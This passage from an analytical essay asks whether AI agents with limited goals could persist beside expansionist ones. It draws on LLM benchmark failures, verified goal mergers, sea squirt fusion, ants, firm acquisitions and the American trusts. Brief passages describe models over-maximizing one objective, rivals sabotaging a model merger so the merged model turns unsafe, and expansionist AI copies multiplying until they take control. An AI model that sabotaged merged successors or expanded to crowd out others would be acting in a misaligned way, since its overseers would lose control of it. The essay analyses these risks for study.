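The scores suggest that these failures have a different cause from the earlier mathematical result, in which an unbounded term dominates a bounded one, although they look similar. Near the end of its worst run, GPT-4o mini chose 325 units, which earned it 325 points for consumption but lost it more than 100,000 for the excess. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained about 0.9 points from the last ten units it put toward the first goal. Putting them toward the second would have added 6.3 points and reduced the penalty for imbalance by ten. An agent that maximized the sum of its scores would have made neither choice. The single-target task used the same formula to reward unlimited consumption, yet the models handled it well.

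Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain, or have learned from training with linear rewards that concentrating on one objective is good enough. The last would be a kind of dominance, but inside the model instead of in the task. Experimenters could test for this by doubling the points for one objective and seeing whether the models then favour that objective. They could test for copying by hiding the record of past actions, which the models don't strictly need for these tasks.

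Whatever the cause, the same fault could defeat an agreed cap on a merged agent's linear goal.

### What would count as a verified merger

To verify that a successor had combined two goals, its parents would have to write down what it should do before they built it. They would need a utility function for each parent that predicts both its answers and its actions, and the results of Ajavi and colleagues and of Zhou and Ackerman suggest that present models don't have one. Combining the two functions, with agreed weights and a normalization, would give a formula that predicts the successor's choices in situations that neither parent had faced. The most informative tests would be choices like the one between X, Y and Z, because a successor that always picked Y couldn't have copied that behavior from either parent.

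The tests would also have to include large gambles and long runs. In one of the *BioBlue* runs, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly at first and began to show runaway behavior only at step 42, so a 40-step test would have missed the problem.

None of these experiments meets that standard. The simulated citizen assembly comes closest because the researchers had the target preferences before they changed the model and then tested it on new scenarios. *Rewarded soups* combined rewards whose formulas were known, but a model can score well on a reward without having it as a goal.

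A rival might also prepare its model to sabotage the merger. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that two models that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe one when merged, so inspecting the original models isn't enough. For now, a company that acquired an agent with limited goals would find it much easier to retrain or replace the agent than to build a successor that gives the agent's goals a specific weight.

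## Organisms that fuse or take over one another

Nobody has yet built an AI system that pursues a planned mix of two earlier agents' goals, but a few organisms combine their bodies, which is the closest thing in nature to a merger. Most animals can't do this. A lion that eats a zebra breaks the meat down into amino acids and fats, and its cubs inherit none of the zebra's genes. The comparison between AI agents and species that share a habitat depends on this limit, because a species that can't absorb its competitors can only crowd them out or kill them. Organisms that fuse don't have goals in the way an AI agent might, so the nearest equivalent to asking whose goal survives is to ask whose genes the joint body passes on.

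### How two sea squirts become one

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* grows in jelly-like patches on rocks, docks and boat hulls. *Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model* notes that the animal's group contains the closest living invertebrate relatives of vertebrates. A larva settles and buds into a colony of genetically identical bodies that share a network of blood vessels. Every week, new buds replace the old bodies, and germline stem cells, which produce the eggs and sperm, move into the new buds.

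When two colonies grow into each other, the vessels at their edges either join or become inflamed and seal themselves off. A single gene, fuhc, controls which happens. Each colony has two copies of the gene, and two colonies fuse if they share at least one version of it. According to *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, most populations contain more than 300 versions.

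With so many versions, the gene works as a test of kinship. If 300 versions were equally common, two unrelated colonies would match about 1.3% of the time. A parent and its offspring always match, because the offspring inherits one of the parent's versions. Full siblings match three times out of four if their parents have four different versions between them, and half-siblings match about half the time.

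Fusion in the wild is more common than chance matches between strangers would predict. *High fusion rates among sibling Botryllus schlosseri recruits* cites estimated fusion rates of 10–20% from field surveys and close to 50% for siblings from one clutch in the laboratory. It also cites a rate of 73% among young colonies in one wild population of another sea squirt, *Botrylloides violaceus*. The rates in *Botryllus* may be high partly because larvae prefer to settle near their relatives. Voskoboynik, Askren and colleagues found this preference when they followed 809 larvae over five years for *Survival Benefits Outweigh Germline Competition Costs in Kin Chimeras*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

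### Whose young the joint colony produces

After fusion, blood cells and germline stem cells can cross from one colony to the other, while other tissues stay in place. A body built by one colony can therefore produce the other's eggs and sperm.

*Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes early evidence from breeding experiments with pigments. Two colonies could each pass on only one pigment, and the pigments differed. The experimenters let the colonies fuse for a few days, separated them, and bred each with a colony that had neither pigment. Some of one colony's young had the other colony's pigment, so they must have come from germ cells that the other colony had left behind. Such young kept appearing for 15 generations of buds, and in a few cases a colony produced only such young.

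DNA tests later let researchers examine the gonads directly. In *Coexistence and Possible Parasitism of Somatic and Germ Cell Lines in Chimeras*, Pancer, Gershon and Rinkevich (1995) found evidence that gonad tissue can contain both partners' cells after two colonies fuse.

Often one partner also absorbs the other's body. Rinkevich, Weissman and Shapira, in *Alloimmune hierarchies and stress-induced reversals in the resorption of chimeric protochordate colonies*, found that mother colonies always absorbed offspring they had produced by self-fertilization, and that a ranking among the offspring determined which absorbed which. The direction of absorption was fairly predictable. When the researchers fused each of two pairs more than 20 times, the direction reversed in only two or three cases.

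But the partner that loses its body may still reproduce through the survivor. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* reports that the absorbed partner's germ cells quite often survive and take over some or all of the surviving colony's gonads. Similarly, a merged AI could keep one original agent's name and hardware but mostly pursue the other's goal.

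### Why some germ cells win

*Stem Cells Are Units of Natural Selection in a Colonial Ascidian* (Laird, De Tomaso and Weissman, 2005) traced these takeovers to the cells themselves. Transplanting cells from one colony to another produced the same rankings as natural fusion.

Fentress and De Tomaso (2023), in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, studied what gives the winning cells their advantage. To find reliable winners and losers, they cut colonies into pieces, which go on growing as separate clones, and let pieces from different colonies fuse. After at least six weekly cycles, they identified which colony had produced each of ten testes. A pair qualified only if one colony had produced all ten, and did so again in every repeat of the experiment. Only 15% of the pairs that could fuse met this standard. When two colonies are evenly matched, both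 contribute eggs and sperm.

The researchers then put germ cells on a porous membrane and measured how many crossed it in four hours. More of the winners' cells crossed, and they moved in larger clusters. A growth factor raised the number of losers' cells that crossed to the winners' level, and drugs that block a signalling pathway reduced the number of winners' cells that crossed. Finally, the researchers injected labelled cells of both kinds into losing colonies. A day later, they found 1.9 times as many winner cells as loser cells at the sites where new gonads form. These experiments don't show that the winners' cells divide faster, or that faster movement decides the contest in a living colony.

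A modest advantage could be enough for one partner to take over if it recurred every week. At 1.9 to 1 per generation of buds, two partners that began with equal shares would reach a ratio of 47 to 1 after six generations. The takeover can also last for years, even if someone cuts the two colonies apart again. If AI mergers worked like this, a right to leave later would give an agent little protection.

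Voskoboynik and colleagues found that in every fused colony they tested, one genotype came to dominate both the gonads and the rest of the body within several weeks, whatever its initial share. The 15% figure may be lower partly because Fentress and De Tomaso counted only complete takeovers that went the same way every time.

The result resembles a badly scaled sum of utilities, in which one goal gets everything. In sea squirts, however, the cause is competition between the partners' cells for places in the gonads. No agreement reserves a share for either partner, so the cells best at occupying those places can take all of them.

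### Why colonies fuse anyway

Fusion seems to help young colonies survive. Voskoboynik and colleagues found that most fusions happened around the first month of life, when mortality is high, and that fused colonies survived better at every age than colonies that had never fused or had rejected a neighbour. They estimate that among relatives this benefit outweighs the risk of losing the germline.

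A colony can pass on more of its genes by fusing with a close relative than by staying apart, even if it produces no young after fusing. Suppose each of two young colonies has a 20% chance of surviving to breed alone and a 40% chance if they fuse, and that a fused colony produces as many young as two separate ones. Suppose also that one colony is certain to lose the whole germline, so all the young are its partner's. If the partner is a stranger, fusing reduces the loser's expected output from 0.2 of a normal colony's to zero. If the partner is a full sibling, each of the partner's young is worth half as much to the loser, genetically, as one of the loser's own. Staying apart is then worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, while fusing is worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

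For AI agents, the equivalent of kinship would be a shared goal. An agent with a limited goal, such as keeping a particular warehouse stocked, would lose little if it merged with a partner that already shared that goal and the partner took over.

According to Stanford Magazine's *What sea squirts teach us about immunity*, Laird suggested in *Cell* that the recognition gene most likely evolved to protect the body from parasitic stem cells. The gene does this indirectly, by making it likely that any cells that take over come from a relative. Recognition doesn't depend on how competitive the partner's cells are, so a colony can fuse with a sibling whose cells will completely displace its germline.

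Some organisms fuse less selectively. Although *Hydractinia*, a relative of jellyfish, has a recognition system that restricts fusion to kin, *Nonclonal coloniality* describes another jellyfish relative, *Ectopleura larynx*, whose colonies form partly when polyps from different eggs fuse. Another sea squirt, *Didemnum vexillum*, also fuses readily, and *High fusibility and chimera prevalence in an invasive colonial ascidian* reports more than one genotype in four of nine colonies.

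Greater size can be reason enough to accept a partner. When food runs out, single-celled slime moulds gather into a slug that crawls away to spread its spores. *The costs and benefits of being a chimera* (2002) found that mixing different clones made a slug less effective, but that a large mixed slug still travelled further than a small one made from a single clone. So a clone that refused to mix would have done worse. An AI that expected an attack might accept an unreliable partner for a similar reason.

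### The bacterium that stayed

A much older merger has lasted without either partner eliminating the other. Probably more than 1.5 billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another single-celled organism. Its descendants are mitochondria, which release most of the usable energy from food in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37, of which 13 carry instructions for proteins. Genes in the cell's nucleus, some of which came from the original bacterium, carry the instructions for the around a thousand other proteins that mitochondria need.

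The bacterium that became mitochondria was fully absorbed as an independent organism, since mitochondria can't live outside a cell, but its descendants are present in almost every animal and plant. Their survival has depended on being useful. Some microbes that live without oxygen have only remnants of mitochondria, with no DNA, and one microbe from the gut of a chinchilla appears to have lost them altogether. The survival of an AI agent whose new owner kept it only for its skills would similarly depend on those skills remaining useful.

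The merger has been stable partly because mitochondria and nuclear genes usually reach the next generation together. When they are inherited differently, conflict can return, even after a billion years. Most plants pass on their mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. In many species, mitochondrial genes have arisen that stop a plant from making pollen. This does the mitochondria no harm and can leave the plant with more resources for seeds. Genes in the nucleus have also evolved to restore the pollen.

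### Ant colonies under a new queen

Ants can take over another species' colony without fusing with it. A young queen of the yellow ant *Lasius umbratus* can't start a colony by herself, so she enters the nest of a related species, such as the black garden ant. If she succeeds, the resident queen dies and the workers raise the intruder's eggs. As the host workers die of old age, the intruder's daughters replace them, until the whole colony belongs to her species.

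This is closer to an acquisition than a merger. The workers feed larvae and guard the nest as before, but their work now benefits a different queen. An agent that runs a farm's irrigation could likewise keep watering the crops for a new owner until that owner had a replacement ready.

Some parasites never replace the host's workers. The ant *Tetramorium inquilinum* produces no workers of its own and lives on food from the host's workers. It leaves the host queen alive, since the colony would run out of workers without her. By analogy, an acquired agent would be safer if its buyer couldn't do the agent's job. A buyer that could run copies of its own AI instead would be more like the yellow ant.

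Ants also screen outsiders, mainly by scent, but parasites can get in by acquiring the colony's smell. Many social parasites are close relatives of their hosts, which may make the deception easier. AI agents that judged partners by a few known signs of shared goals could be deceived in the same way.

### What AI agents could do differently

Sea squirts check a single gene to decide whether to fuse. They can't examine the partner's stem cells, predict which will win, or agree on how to share the gonads. Two AIs could run trial versions of their proposed successor and abandon the merger if either goal began to disappear. They could also write a fixed share for each goal into the design. How often sea squirts lose their germline is therefore weak evidence of how often a well-designed value handshake would fail.

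The comparison is more useful for a joint entity whose parts can still multiply separately, like the hundreds of thousands of copies of two AIs in the AI Futures Project's story. Suppose a satiable agent and an expansionist one each contribute 1,000 copies. The satiable agent needs no more, while the expansionist's copies increase by 10% a week. After a year, the satiable agent's copies make up 0.7% of the total. If control depends on numbers, the satiable agent has lost almost all of its control without any attack or broken promise. A limit on copying would prevent this, and so would merging into a single successor whose parts can't multiply separately.

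Sea squirts evolved their screening over a vast number of encounters, in which colonies that fused with the wrong neighbours tended to leave fewer descendants. Two AIs merging for the first time would have no such history, and a mistake in designing their successor could be permanent.

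## Statistical studies of which firms are bought and which persist

Companies, unlike AIs, have been buying one another for well over a century. Some of their owners resemble satiable agents, because they want a business of a certain size and no larger. If satiable agents give up their surplus for little in return, we might expect these owners to sell readily and at low prices, leaving the economy to people who always want more.

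### Owners who want to stay small

In *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, Hurst and Pugsley (2011) used a survey of 1,214 Americans who were starting a business to test economists' common assumption that people do so to innovate and grow. In 2006, interviewers asked them whether they wanted the business to be as large as possible, or a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. Only 24% wanted it as large as possible, and the median founder expected to have four employees after five years. Founders could give two reasons for starting the business. Half gave a personal one, such as being their own boss or enjoying the work, while 34% mentioned income.

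Most small firms stay small. Hurst and Pugsley cite a 2003 Federal Reserve survey in which 66% of firms with fewer than 20 employees had the same number as three years earlier, and only 21% had more. In another group, founded in 2004, only 11% of the firms that survived to 2008 had added more than five employees.

Founders with modest aims don't seem to fail more often. Those who gave personal reasons for starting a business were at least as likely to be in business in 2010 as those who had a new product or business idea. One explanation is that people who enjoy running a business will put up with poor profits. Hurst and Pugsley also cite evidence that the median owner earns less over time than they would in a job, so many owners in effect give up income for independence. But we can learn little about buyouts from this comparison, because a business counted as surviving only if its founder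 still earned revenue from it, which groups founders who sold with those who closed. The group still earning revenue in 2010 was also small, at 162.

An owner can want a small firm without having a bounded goal. A plumber or dentist may stay small because the work depends on one person's skill, and hiring more people would add little profit. Such an owner could want unlimited money but see no way to get it by expanding.

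Other polls seem to contradict the survey. NFIB's *Growth* (2011), a poll by an American small-business lobby, found that 72% of small employers wanted to grow over the next five years. 10,000 Small Businesses Voices (2025), a campaign for small-business owners, reported that 74% planned to grow, although only 41% expected to create jobs.

The difference is partly one of scale. Of the NFIB owners who wanted to grow, 43% wanted to add only one to four employees, and 19% wanted to add ten or more. An owner who wants to go from two employees to four wants to double the firm, but could still manage it with "a few key employees". A satiable agent that hasn't yet secured its core would also want to grow. The polls don't show whether these owners would stop once they reached their target.

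Small firms survive in great numbers but hold a small share of the economy's resources. In 2007, firms with fewer than 20 employees made up 90% of American firms with paid staff, but had about 20% of the employees and 15% of the sales. This looks more like a world where agents with limited goals keep small, secure holdings than one where they coexist with others at full size. The comparison is imperfect because most of these firms never had a large surplus to sell.

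### What family owners would charge

Owners who care about more than money may ask a high price for their independence. In *Family Control and Family Firm Valuation by Family CEOs*, Zellweger, Kellermanns and colleagues (2012) asked the heads of family firms for the lowest price at which they would sell the whole company to someone outside the family, which is almost exactly a reservation price. They received usable answers from 82 Swiss and 148 German owners, and compared firms with similar cash flow, size, recent performance and risk.

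In both countries, owners who hoped to pass the firm on to the next generation wanted a higher price for it. The results imply that a German owner who scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of this intention would ask about 12% more for an otherwise similar firm. The Swiss figure is about 34%, but it is very uncertain because the sample included so few Swiss owners. The share of the firm the family owned made no clear difference to the price, and how long the family had owned the firm made little or no difference.

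German owners also said they would accept 22% less on average from a relative than from an outsider. An owner who wanted €10 million from an outsider would sell to a relative for €7.8 million, so the outsider would have to pay 28% more. The wish to pass on the firm had no significant effect on the price for relatives, presumably because selling to them would keep the firm in the family.

Zellweger and colleagues didn't value the firms independently, so they couldn't measure how far each price exceeded the firm's financial value. The prices are what owners said they would accept, and an owner facing a real offer might take less. Most owners who received the questionnaire didn't answer the question about price.

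The high prices don't refute the theory that a satiable agent would sell its surplus cheaply, because owners were asked about selling the whole firm. A family that wants to run its firm for generations needs to control it, so control belongs to its core. Zellweger and colleagues suggest that families may see giving up part of what they value quite differently from giving up all of it. They contrast their results with a study of Spanish olive oil mills, in which families became less reluctant to give up some control by joining a cooperative as their firms passed from the founders to later stages of management. A family that joined a cooperative could still own its mill and work in it. A better test would ask owners what they would charge for spare land or a minority stake.

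### When an owner sells anyway

A high reservation price prevents a sale only if no buyer values the firm more. Private equity firms, which use investors' money to buy companies and later resell them, have bought many veterinary and dental practices once owned by the people who worked in them.

Suppose a dental practice makes a profit of $200,000 a year after paying its owner a normal salary, and another dentist would pay five times that, or $1 million. The owner values her independence and wants 28% more, or $1.28 million. A private equity firm that can combine the practice with fifty others might expect to resell the chain at ten times its profit, so it values the practice at $2 million. It can pay the owner the price she wants and still expect to gain $720,000. An expansionist AI could similarly buy out an owner who valued independence, as long as it could get enough extra value from what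 the owner held.

The premium may also disappear when an owner retires. Zellweger and colleagues note that the wish to keep a firm in the family can fade if no relative is able and willing to run it. A dentist who would have refused any offer at 50 might accept an ordinary one at 65. Such a sale happens because people age and some have no successor, so it is weak evidence about an AI agent that can keep running indefinitely. But a human owner of the agent may still retire or die, and the heirs may want the money.

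### Buying a rival to close it

Some companies buy a rival's project to end it. In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had the only American drug of its kind for infantile spasms and some other rare conditions. In 2013, it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and didn't develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses the case to introduce a broader study of such purchases.

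Buyers rarely admit to this motive, so Cunningham and colleagues inferred it from what happened to over 16,000 drug projects. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same biological mechanism. After the purchase, overlapping projects had a 13.4% chance of showing signs of development in a given year, compared with 17.5% for other acquired projects. Before the purchase, the two groups had similar rates of development.

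To estimate how many purchases were killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that overlapping purchases were of two kinds. Some were killer acquisitions, with no chance of development, and the rest had the usual 17.5% chance. If ν is the share of killers among overlapping purchases, then

(1 − ν) × 17.5% = 13.4%

which gives ν = 23.4%. Overlapping purchases were 22.7% of the total, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of all acquisitions, or 46 a year. If the other overlapping projects would instead have developed at the 19.9% rate of projects that nobody bought, the estimate rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year. Both figures could be too low, because a buyer might continue a project for a while before ending it, and because a buyer with experience of similar drugs should otherwise develop them better than average.

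Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. The gap remained when they looked only at companies with a single drug, so buyers weren't just keeping the best of several projects. The buyers' later drugs were no more chemically similar to those they had bought, which suggests that they weren't reusing the technology. They didn't seem to be buying companies for their staff either, since only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer. The gap was concentrated in markets with few competitors and among buyers whose own patents had a long time left to run, the cases in which a new drug would cost the buyer most.

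These sellers don't seem to have accepted low prices. Where the price was public, buyers paid no less for overlapping companies than for others. A killer acquisition is valuable because it protects the buyer's profits, so a seller that understands this can ask for a share of those profits, even if its own project would earn little.

Modest goals would protect an AI agent from this kind of purchase only if they also kept it out of the buyer's market. An agent that sells cheap irrigation software to a few farms might not want to expand, but its product could still reduce a larger company's profits. In the drug data, overlap made an acquisition almost four times as likely. A separate niche therefore offers some protection, which is consistent with the ecological argument, but a product that a rival could copy or extend may be a threat even if its maker stays small.

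### Small brewers among giants

In American brewing, small specialists multiplied while the largest companies took over most of the market. The number of traditional lager brewers fell from 421 in 1947 to 24 in 2001, and the four largest raised their share of domestic production from 17% to 94%. Only two of 1947's ten largest brewers were left by the early 2000s, and one of them, Pabst, paid Miller to make its beer. Yet George (2002), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the country went from 43 brewing firms in 1983 to more than 1,400 breweries by mid-2000. Nearly all the newcomers were small brewers that emphasised craft and taste.

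Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement?*, explain this with resource partitioning theory. Large companies compete for the centre of the market, where there are the most customers and the greatest savings from size. Some of them fail, and the survivors take over most of their customers. But each failed company had also served some people with slightly different tastes, and the survivors may find it too expensive to please them all, which leaves room for specialists. The theory predicts that more specialists will open and fewer will close as the centre becomes more concentrated. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, found support for the theory in the American wine industry between 1941 and 1990.

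Cost was only part of the reason the large brewers failed to take over the specialist market as well. When sales of specialist beer began doubling every year, they introduced their own versions, some of them just as good and more consistent. These didn't stop the small brewers, whose customers wanted beer from a small independent producer. Some large brewers hid their connection to their specialist brands, and craft brewers tried to expose it.

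This makes craft breweries awkward to buy, because their beer may lose some appeal once drinkers learn who owns them. Large brewers have bought them anyway. A buyer can reduce the damage by keeping the name and recipe and saying little about the new owner. To drinkers, the brewery would seem to have survived, although its owner could close it or change the beer at any time. Growth can also damage a small brewer's identity. In UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Swaminathan advises successful owners to be careful about expanding, so an owner content to stay small may have a commercial advantage.

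Specialists lose this protection if their customers don't care who makes the product. George reports that drinkers in Hong Kong associated home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene. Small American airlines found it useful to advertise their links with large ones. In the wine industry, specialists did worse when large producers could convincingly present themselves as specialists.

An AI agent with limited goals would resemble a craft brewer if people preferred to deal with an independent agent. But if a neighbour wanted its land or electricity, there might be no customers to object. Cheap AI labour could also make it profitable for one company to serve every unusual taste, which would remove the gap that resource partitioning depends on.

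Counts of small breweries vary a lot with what they include. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives 413 breweries in 2000 and 4,733 in 2019. The first figure is far below Stanford's, probably because it leaves out brewpubs, which sell most of their beer on the premises. UC Davis counted 417 microbreweries and 928 brewpubs in 1999. Despite the long-term growth, the number of microbreweries fell by over 16% between 1998 and 2002. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, reports that craft beer's share of production was 5% in 2010 and more than doubled within a few years. Large brewers and importers still had most of the market.

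### How often firms are bought

Drug development has some of the best records of what happens to small projects. Of the 16,015 projects that Cunningham and colleagues followed, 78% never changed hands through an acquisition. But many of these were recent, so buyers had had less time to acquire them. The older projects better indicate the long-run rate.

| Project began | Never acquired | Acquired without overlap | Acquired with overlap |
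| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 or earlier | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| 1996–2000 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 2001–2005 | 79% | 16% | 4% |
| 2006–2010 | 90% | 8% | 2% |

About 40% of the oldest projects changed owners, which is a high rate for an industry where each small company might hope to develop its own drug. Not all of the other 60% survived, because drug projects often fail for scientific or financial reasons. The 40% is also a share of projects, not firms, and a single purchase can transfer several projects.

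Ordinary businesses disappear quickly as well. Of the 4,928 firms founded in 2004 in Hurst and Pugsley's sample, 2,617 (53%) survived through 2008. The sample deliberately included extra technology companies, so the rate for all new firms may differ. The other 47% can't all be counted as absorbed, since a failed restaurant, for example, can close without anyone buying it. An independent firm with a very determined owner can still fail for lack of customers.

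None of these studies tracks owners from when they first state their goals until they sell or close their firm. Researchers could do this by asking new owners how large a business would satisfy them, then recording every offer they receive. If owners with modest aims sold spare assets cheaply but refused to sell the whole firm, this would closely match the theory. If they accepted offers for the whole firm as often as other owners, a satiable goal would protect a firm less than its high core price suggests.

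The results would still depend on the law. Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases of firms with overlapping projects cluster just below the size at which American companies have to notify the competition authorities, and that buyers are more likely to end the projects in this group. Buyers apparently try to avoid scrutiny, so they might make more of these purchases if nobody were checking. Courts also stop a large brewer from seizing a small one, a protection that a satiable AI might not have.

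Tax and subsidy rules can keep firms small for reasons unrelated to their owners' goals. Hurst and Pugsley point out that governments don't tax the pleasure of being one's own boss, and that some American subsidies end when a firm grows past a certain size. Even an owner who wants more money might therefore keep the firm small. Conversely, some firms come up for sale only because their owners retire or die.

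Modern firms are therefore a better guide to how satiable agents would fare with enforceable property rights than without them. The American trusts of the 1890s, which formed while competition law was new and weak, come closer to the second, harder case.

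## The American trusts, 1890 to 1920

A trust was originally an arrangement in which the owners of competing firms gave their shares to one group of trustees, who ran the firms together. Americans soon used the word for any giant company formed from rivals. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 in response to a few such companies, but the act became an important tool of policy only after 1904. Between those dates, a company with enough money could buy most of its rivals, although property law still protected owners who refused to sell.

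### Three thousand firms in ten years

Between 1895 and 1904, about 300 American firms a year were absorbed in mergers, three times the rate of the next ten years. Creanza, an economist, calls this the largest merger wave in the country's history. Naomi Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement*, counts more than 150 consolidations that combined competing firms into giants with dominant market shares. More than sixty of them formed in 1899.

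Lamoreaux argues that the merger wave wasn't inevitable. New methods of mass production required expensive factories, which owners would rather run at low prices than leave idle. Many of these industries grew very quickly after 1887, and a deep depression began in 1893. The price wars that followed were so severe that agreements to keep prices up repeatedly collapsed. When share prices recovered at the end of the decade, owners merged whole industries to stop the competition. A satiable agent would face this kind of pressure if it had to earn its electricity in a crowded market, but not if it had a niche of its own.

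The law also encouraged mergers. *The Market That Antitrust Built* (Dobbin and Dowd, 2000) explains that American railways had managed competition through cartels until antitrust law banned these in 1897. Some railways then wanted to destroy their rivals, but financiers preferred friendly mergers and threatened to withhold capital from predatory railways. A law that banned agreements between AI agents but allowed mergers could similarly push them toward absorption.

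### Did Standard Oil buy its rivals or ruin them?

Standard Oil had about 10% of American oil refining in 1870 and probably 75% by 1888. It acquired 123 refineries and about a hundred other businesses, and dismantled at least 75 of the refineries. For decades, most people believed that it had won by predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until competitors give up and then raising prices again.

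McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that this would have been foolish. A company that forces the price down has to serve the customers it attracts, so it sells more at a loss than its rivals do. Suppose a company has 75% of a market of 100 million gallons, and the price falls to one cent per gallon below cost. The company loses $750,000, while all its rivals together lose $250,000. The rivals can also close temporarily, leaving it to bear all the losses. Even if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy their refineries cheaply and start again.

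Buying the rivals avoids these losses and brings monopoly profits immediately. The buyer can pay with shares in the monopoly, so the sellers gain too. David Reighard built three refineries and sold them to Standard. The last two had cost at most $250,000 each, and he received about $1.27 million for them, nearly all in Standard's certificates. He testified that the premium was as much as he could have earned in 15 or 20 years. Many sellers also stayed on as managers. When Standard bought the refiner Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle in 1901, it kept all but three of the staff, and the son of the firm's head later became president of Standard Oil of New Jersey.

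McGee searched the 13,500-page record of the government's case against Standard and found no refiner forced to sell by predatory pricing. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that failing to find proof of predation doesn't prove there was none. McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, and when witnesses disagreed, he tended to treat the disagreement as support for his view. He also didn't mention a 1907 report by the US Bureau of Corporations, which gave figures for a price war in St. Louis in 1896, when Standard's local company went from a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents.

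Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, reviewed the same trial record as McGee and reached the opposite conclusion. Standard's managers and salesmen had testified to selling below cost in several states. Leslie thinks their definition of predation is too broad because it would include an efficient company that cuts its price but never sells at a loss. He accepts, however, that some of their cases involved prices below cost.

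Both sides may be partly right. The testimony makes it hard to believe that Standard never sold at a loss to hurt a competitor. But most of the testimony concerns oil sales to shops and households, so it doesn't show that Standard acquired its 123 refineries this way.

A price war could also force a rival to accept limits without driving it out of business. Standard fought the Cornplanter refining company in Boston until the two agreed to share the market, and the price of oil rose from 6.5 to 10 cents within days. According to Dalton and Esposito, Cornplanter had to give up 80% of its sales there. It still survived, and its capital grew from $10,000 to $450,000 in twenty years. The Bureau of Corporations reported that Standard left some competitors alone as long as they kept their sales within limits it considered reasonable. A firm that wanted to stay small could have met that condition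 easily, but it would have depended on Standard not lowering the limit.

### How a price war makes rivals cheaper

McGee accepted that predatory pricing could pay if it lowered the cost of buying rivals by enough to cover the losses, and he suggested checking what buyers had paid for them. He doubted that it would lower the cost that much, because the rivals' owners would know that the low prices were temporary.

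His calculation compares one price war with one purchase, but a war can also frighten the owners of firms that were not attacked. Suppose a firm is worth 100 to its owner if left alone and 30 if attacked. An owner who sees a 10% chance of attack values it at 93. If the owner then sees a neighbour attacked and raises the estimate to 70%, the value falls to 51. A buyer that wants ten such firms could save 420, enough to justify a war that cost 200.

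The tobacco industry offers evidence of this effect. Malcolm Burns has described how American Tobacco came to dominate chewing tobacco, partly through a "plug war" in the mid-1890s. In a separate 1986 study, he examined whether the trust paid less for its rivals as it fought more price wars, and concluded that the wars had made rivals cheaper to buy, including those that sold without a fight. The trust seems to have cut prices mainly to get rivals to sell. The Bureau of Corporations recounted many price cuts meant to force smaller firms into the trust but only one that crippled an independent manufacturer, and the trust bought that firm too.

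Firms might also sell out cheaply because they are badly run, so it helps to know what they could have earned without a price war. Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, could estimate this for sugar because refining was simple. Any refiner needed about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar and 26 cents of other costs to make 100 pounds of refined sugar. Genesove and Mullin found that the American Sugar Refining Company (the sugar trust) twice responded to large new competitors with about two years of very low prices, often at or below cost.

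The second war ended in 1900, when three competing refiners merged into a company that the trust's president controlled. The refiners accepted payments worth $423,000 a year. To accept that price, they must have expected to earn only about 4 cents per hundred pounds by staying independent, although even tough competition without predation should have earned them about 13 cents. They therefore sold for less than a third of what their businesses should have been worth. The trust saved at least $936,000 a year, and perhaps as much as $4.07 million, which is an annual return of between 4% and 19% on the roughly $21 million that the price war had cost it.

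By mid-1891, during the earlier price war, the trust's president had secretly bought 45% of a refinery that Claus Spreckels had built in Philadelphia to compete with the trust. The trust then negotiated for the rest, but kept the price war going so that three other Philadelphia refiners would expect more losses. The three sold for stock worth $10.8 million. If they had known about the deal, they could have expected to earn about $4.45 million a year together, and would presumably have asked for much more. Many of the sellers learned of the secret stake only from testimony in 1912. American Tobacco similarly cut prices through "bogus independents", companies it secretly owned.

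McGee expected other investors to bid for distressed plants, which would keep the plants' prices up. But *Predatory pricing strategic theory and legal policy* points out that a defeated rival's assets are worth most to the predator, because no other buyer gains market power by owning them. A frightened seller may therefore get no better offer than the predator's.

These purchases were legally voluntary, but the buyer had created part of the danger that made selling attractive. Satiable agents, which are easy to extort, would be especially vulnerable to this tactic. An expansionist neighbour might attack only one of them and then be able to buy out many others cheaply.

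### New rivals and the courts

Most consolidations lost their dominance. Higher prices attracted new firms, and Lamoreaux found that most consolidations were less efficient than these newcomers. Standard Oil faced 38 competing refineries in 1895 and 123 in 1906, although it was still buying rivals.

The Whiskey Trust tried to keep newcomers out by paying distributors not to carry their brands. Troesken found in *Exclusive Dealing and the Whiskey Trust, 1890-1895* that this failed partly because rivals could cheaply move into other stages of the business. In his view, this competition restrained the trust more than the many antitrust suits against it did.

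Entry could be profitable even when the trust fought back. Spreckels earned about 18% a year on his Philadelphia refinery, including what the trust paid him for it, so his venture turned out much as if he had entered to be bought out. Several smaller refiners did even better, because the trust left them alone for years before it attacked. Claus Doscher was the only entrant who lost money. He spent $4 million on a refinery, faced a price war immediately and sold for $2.24 million.

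U.S. Steel lasted much longer. It controlled so much iron ore that newcomers struggled to compete, and it led a small group of steelmakers for decades. But Lamoreaux argues that this lack of competition eventually harmed the American industry, when steelmakers abroad developed new technology. Even the most secure of these companies could therefore decline, but only after a very long time.

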